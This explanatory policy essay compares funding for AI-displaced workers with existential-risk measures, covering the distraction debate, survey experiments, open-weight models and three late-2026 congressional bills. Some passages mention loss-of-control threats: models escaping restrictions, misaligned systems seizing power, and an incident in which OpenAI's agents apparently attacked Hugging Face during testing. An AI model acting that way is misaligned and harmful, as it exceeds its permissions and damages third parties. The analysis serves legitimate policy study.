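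This checkpoint has the advantage of coming before superintelligence, and a leading developer accepts it in principle. But it is hard to decide when a company has reached it, because automation increases gradually and staff might approve the AI's decisions without really understanding them. Anthropic has published a chart showing how much of its work is at each level of automation, and the highest level was still at 0%. Narayanan found it somewhat unclear what that level would look like. In STABL's first tests, Kapoor and colleagues found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Tests like these could help define the checkpoint, but outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use.

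The invented losses show how reliable a warning would have to be. Suppose the government starts with transition-first and switches to existential-first if a warning comes in time. If AI stays normal, the loss is 10. If strong AGI arrives, the loss is 75 with a timely switch and 100 without one. If *p* is 10%, this plan beats the mixed policy only if the chance of a timely warning is above 44%. If *p* is 20%, that chance must be above 64%. False alarms would raise both figures.

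Waiting is therefore a sensible plan for someone who thinks strong AGI is unlikely and trusts the warning system, but a poor one for someone who expects the decisive steps to happen within a few months inside one company. A government could make waiting less risky by paying for the tests now and deciding in advance what result would make it change course. Otherwise it might spend those months arguing about whether the warning was real.

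### What skeptics have to allow

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams considers what follows if someone doubts that strong AGI is close but isn't certain. He divides the view he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will soon automate the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterward.

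Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible skepticism, which he attributes to Narayanan among others. Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not assume that human abilities are beyond the reach of machines. But they think that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that few claims are more extraordinary than that AI will bring the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years.

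Williams sees two limits to this skepticism. None of the arguments for it is decisive, so skeptics must allow that the other side may be right, and he thinks this "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". The best skeptical arguments also concern only the speed and scale of AI's development, not its direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual.

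In the invented example, transition-first stops being the best policy when *p* passes about 5%, whether existential-first loses 14 or 30 in a normal world. A skeptic who is 90% sure that strong AGI will not arrive within the decade should therefore choose the mixed policy. To defend transition-first, the skeptic would have to be more than 95% sure, or show that the real losses are very different from the invented ones.

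In the statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* side that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. They do not agree that greater capabilities will lead to a loss of control. Williams's point about direction is therefore a good reason to prepare for far more capable AI, but it does not by itself show how dangerous that AI would be.

Speed also affects how much early preparation can achieve. If strong AGI arrives gradually, developers can test their control methods on weaker systems and correct mistakes before the stakes become extreme. Suppose that in this slower case transition-first would lose 40 and the mixed policy 36, instead of 100 and 80. The mixed policy still loses 1 more than transition-first if AI stays normal, but now loses only 4 less if strong AGI arrives, so it is better only when *p* is above 20%. A skeptic who puts *p* at 10% could then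 agree with Williams about the direction of AI and still reasonably spend most of the money on workers and institutions.

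## Where the two sets of priorities compete and where they agree

A government can pay for both control research and help for displaced workers, but public attention and legislators' time are harder to divide. Some critics think that talk of extinction has already drawn attention away from the harms AI is causing now. If they are right, a policy that covers both could fail even with enough money, because too few people would push for the part that helps workers and institutions.

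### The distraction claim

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* as one source of the claim. The editors argued that fear of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to race, helps technology companies attract investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought this fear let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a similar accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said executives advertise their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing the systems' faults, while lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

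Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that whatever tech executives believe or intend, warnings about extinction give them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage that AI already does. Her claim is easier to test than Gebru's, because a distraction can occur even if everyone is sincere.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as a causal chain. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives executives more influence over policy, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. Present harms then get less attention than they otherwise would.

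They judged these claims "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings about extinction do. Tobacco and energy companies had great influence over policy while usually playing down the risks of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

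Medium-term and existential concerns sometimes compete. For example, a developer could spend months removing biased and abusive material from its training data. Someone worried about discrimination might think that time well spent, while someone worried about loss of control might think the work did nothing to reduce the main danger.

Some of this evidence is now out of date. Swoboda and colleagues saw little sign that companies were steering public discussion toward future risks, but in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for slower development because of the danger to humanity. However, Swoboda and colleagues had warned that such talk would be risky for a company because it would probably lead to more regulation. Within three months, members of Congress had proposed letting the government block dangerous models. One of the seven authors works at the Future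 of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so critics may want a more independent assessment.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the *Nature* editorial directly in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggested this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. The principle is a good reason not to dismiss extinction risk, but it does not determine how much attention that risk should get. Price wanted people to work on both kinds of risk and thought the quarrel between the two camps was an unnecessary distraction.

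### What happened when people read the headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that such narratives do distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

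Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with short introductions, while the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

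The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12* |
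| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. The headlines about extinction did not change that order.

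Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, although an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a wave of misinformation. The ratings probably reflect a general feeling that each kind of harm is serious rather than a comparison of how large the harms are.

The experiments show that five headlines do not make people care noticeably less about bias or lost jobs, but they cannot show the effect of months of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas newspapers, legislatures and foundations have to divide limited space, time and money. An editor might care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still replace a story about it with one about extinction.

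Talking about present harms may even be a better way to get people to act on AI than warning of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about lost jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Public alarm about extinction surged ten months later, so such warnings can get attention, but it is too early to know whether it will last.

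### The alarm of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which quickly became a major news story. Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy discussion of AI that month. In October, Ball complained in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had asked too few questions about where the claims came from because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but thought the constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse.

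These are commentators' impressions. A proper test would compare the number of stories about topics such as surveillance or hiring software before and after Coxon resigned. Lennard found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing when they spoke. But that opposition had grown despite years of warnings about extinction, which suggests the two concerns can coexist.

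The evidence on Congress is a little better. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Much of that delay came before Coxon's resignation, so the alarm that followed cannot explain it. More likely causes are partisan disagreement and President Trump's opposition to regulation, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described that week.

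The alarm seems to have influenced which bills came next, since the most ambitious proposals of the autumn were about advanced AI. But it distracted legislators only if they would otherwise have worked on jobs or discrimination, and they might just as easily have done nothing about AI.

The evidence about funders is weaker still. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund work on both economic effects and AI safety, but its plans do not show how it would have divided the money if extinction had received less attention. Grants also take months to arrange, so this autumn's alarm will probably affect next year's budgets more than this year's.

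### Policies that both camps accept

The Asterisk statement includes six policy points that both the *AI 2027* side and Narayanan and Kapoor support. The table gives one way each could help in either future.

| Policy | If AI stays normal | If strong AGI arrives soon |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment | Makes ordinary products more dependable | May keep superhuman systems on people's side |
| No AI control of critical systems | Prevents an unreliable program from causing a blackout | Denies a misaligned system power it could use against people |
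| Transparency and independent audits | Helps buyers and courts identify faulty products | Helps outsiders find a dangerous system early |
| Technical expertise in government | Helps officials enforce the law and buy AI sensibly | Helps officials recognize an emergency and coordinate a response |
| Beneficial diffusion | Raises productivity and shows where AI fails | Gives defenders better tools before the worst attacks |
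| No secret intelligence explosion | Lets the public check companies' claims about progress | Gives governments a chance to intervene |

Audits would work best alongside other measures that both sides also support. Both want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safeguards for independent researchers who test AI systems. They also want companies to promptly disclose new capabilities, safety incidents and the methods they use to control their models to the public. An employee might notice a rapid change that an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss.

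The agreement on critical systems might not last. Both sides oppose giving *current* AI independent control of nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* side thinks people might reasonably hand over some important decisions later, once developers have rigorously shown that a system is safe, but Narayanan opposes letting even aligned AI systems run companies. The two sides could therefore support the same ban today but disagree later about whether to grant a company an exemption.

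The signatories' agreement on diffusion is also limited. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, but they do not recommend putting it into everything as fast as possible. Faster adoption could also put more workers out of a job before new jobs appear. None of the six points includes retraining, income support or other direct help for those workers, so the list covers many of the measures for making AI safe but very few for dealing with unemployment.

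### Agreeing on the policy but not the reason

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had suggested this kind of cooperation in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two judges can reach the same verdict despite different theories of how to interpret the law. Stix and Maas proposed that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns could likewise work together on selected AI policies while keeping their separate views.

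A speed limit shows the strength and weakness of such agreements. One neighbor wants it because cars are noisy, and another because children play near the road. They can campaign together for years without settling which problem is worse. If everyone buys a quiet electric car, the first neighbor may lose interest and leave the second to defend the limit alone.

A law requiring audits could run into similar trouble. Suppose auditors have 100 working days for each model. People worried about present harms might want them to spend most of that time checking whether the model treats patients or job applicants fairly, while people worried about loss of control might want them to test whether it can escape its restrictions. Both groups would support the law but disagree about how to carry it out.

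Some organizations are cooperating across this divide. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, along with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations and no federal override of stronger state laws.

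Among its reasons, the letter cited products that endanger users and "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", so a signatory could care much more about one than the other. But all three demands were about advanced AI. The signatories listed safety rules for children's chatbots among other measures that deserved attention but were not part of the minimum they expected. This is at least a small sign that a broad coalition can put a present harm second, even when it includes groups that work on that harm.

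### Nonproliferation against resilience

The two sides agree much less on who should be allowed to build powerful AI. Nonproliferation could mean licenses for developers, limits on the sale of advanced chips or a ban on publishing the most capable models. These measures have clear advantages if strong AGI is close. A regulator can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than 500, and five companies are more likely to agree to stop. Criminals would also find it harder to get hold of a dangerous model.

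If AI stays normal, restricting it to five companies could do a lot of harm. They could raise prices, decide which businesses get access and use their profits to influence the rules. Thousands of hospitals, banks and schools would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all at once. A society with many developers is more resilient, partly because it has alternatives when a model fails. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that governments could enforce nonproliferation for long, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling.

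Nonproliferation has drawbacks even for someone concerned only with existential risk. A misaligned system might be easier to contain if only a few companies could build one, but those companies, or a government that controlled them, would find it easier to seize power. Decentralization makes a human takeover harder but requires more people to handle dangerous systems safely. No arrangement minimizes both dangers, so a planner has to judge which is greater.

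#### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company, researchers can examine how it works, and a small business does not have to worry that a supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product.

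The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. If a closed model turns out to help users build a weapon, its developer can block those requests or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded it. Thousands may already have copies, and some of them can train away its refusals.

This danger depends on how much an open model adds to what people can already do. Withholding the model achieves little if a search engine gives criminals the same help, but the case for withholding it is much stronger if it lets a beginner do something that only a few experts could do before. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for new dangers but not restrict them yet. This approach is reasonable as long as tests reveal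 a dangerous capability before the weights are public, since monitoring afterward can only help people prepare for the damage.

A delayed release could partly serve both aims. A developer could give a new model to companies that maintain important software, wait three months while they look for and fix weaknesses, and then publish the weights. Smaller firms would still get the model, only later. This compromise would be much less useful against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than updating software.

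#### Limits on the pace of development

Slower progress might seem to help everyone, since it would give alignment researchers more time and let workers adjust more gradually. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

The danger of losing control of AI depends mainly on how quickly AI companies make their systems more capable, while the disruption to work depends more on how quickly employers adopt those systems. Even if every company stopped improving its models tomorrow, employers could spend years finding new ways to replace workers with the models they already have. Rules that slowed the use of AI in offices would protect some of those workers but would not stop a developer from using a far more powerful system to do its own research.

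Limits can also strengthen the companies that are already ahead. Suppose a law lets every developer's models improve by at most 20% a year, on a scale where the leader scores 100 and its challenger 60. After three years at that rate, the leader would score 173 and the challenger 104, widening the gap from 40 points to 69, and the challenger could not legally catch up. A limit that applied only above a score of 150 would slow the leader while leaving the challenger free to improve.

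Opponents of a slowdown also say it would delay useful technology, such as better medical research, and might let less careful countries take the lead. Supporters reply that the delay would be temporary, while a loss of control might not be. The strength of that reply depends on how likely strong AGI is in the next few years and whether other countries would slow down too. A limit adopted by only one country would have many of the same drawbacks but less of the benefit.

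### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

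| Provision | Proposal | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of advanced models | All three | Both |
| No override of stronger state laws | All three | Both |
| Liability for unintended harm to third parties | SAFE AI Act | Both |
| Government approval before release | MONITOR Act | Preventing catastrophe |
| Testing before a company uses a model internally | SAFE AI Act | Preventing catastrophe |
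| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act | Preventing catastrophe |

Evaluations would serve both aims only if evaluators looked for ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organizations to test models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would gain the technical knowledge that both camps want governments to have. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not have to fix a problem that an evaluation revealed unless it was serious enough for the government to block the model.

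Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act of July as setting uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, but the revised bill would let stronger state laws stand. This matters to people on both sides of the debate because states can act on a danger while Congress is still arguing about it. But companies may have to follow several sets of rules, which is easier for a large company with many lawyers than for a small one.

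The SAFE AI Act's liability provision partly addresses Gebru's complaint that companies want to avoid responsibility. If an AI agent hacked a business while carrying out an unrelated task, its developer would be liable for the damage. This would encourage developers to prevent accidents, including ones that might become catastrophic. But it would do little about systemic harms, such as lower wages or mass surveillance, which can occur when AI works as intended.

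Testing models before a company uses them internally is aimed more directly at loss of control. Rules that apply only to public releases could miss incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents did damage during testing. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require "meaningful human oversight" of development and limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, the checkpoint that Narayanan has proposed.

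The MONITOR Act's approval system is the clearest example of the conflict over nonproliferation. Government approval could stop a dangerous release, but a long and expensive process would favor richer companies, because a small developer might run out of money while waiting for an answer. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring approval only for the most capable models and setting a deadline for each decision.

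Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the act passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues replaced their slower forecasts with one in which a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If that forecast is right, much of the act could come too late, but if strong AGI is twenty years away, it would be worth waiting 18 months to set up a competent regulator.

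None of the main provisions Hashim and colleagues describe deals with wages, retraining or income support. The new regulator could ask developers which jobs their models can do, but employers have most of the information about whom they hire and dismiss. Safety incident reports would not provide that information, because firms can hire fewer young people without any AI system malfunctioning.

Helping those workers would probably require a separate bill, with its own budget, to fund apprenticeships or support people whose earnings fall. The bill would not conflict with the three proposals, but it would compete with them for time in Congress, where 11 AI bills were already waiting for a vote in September.
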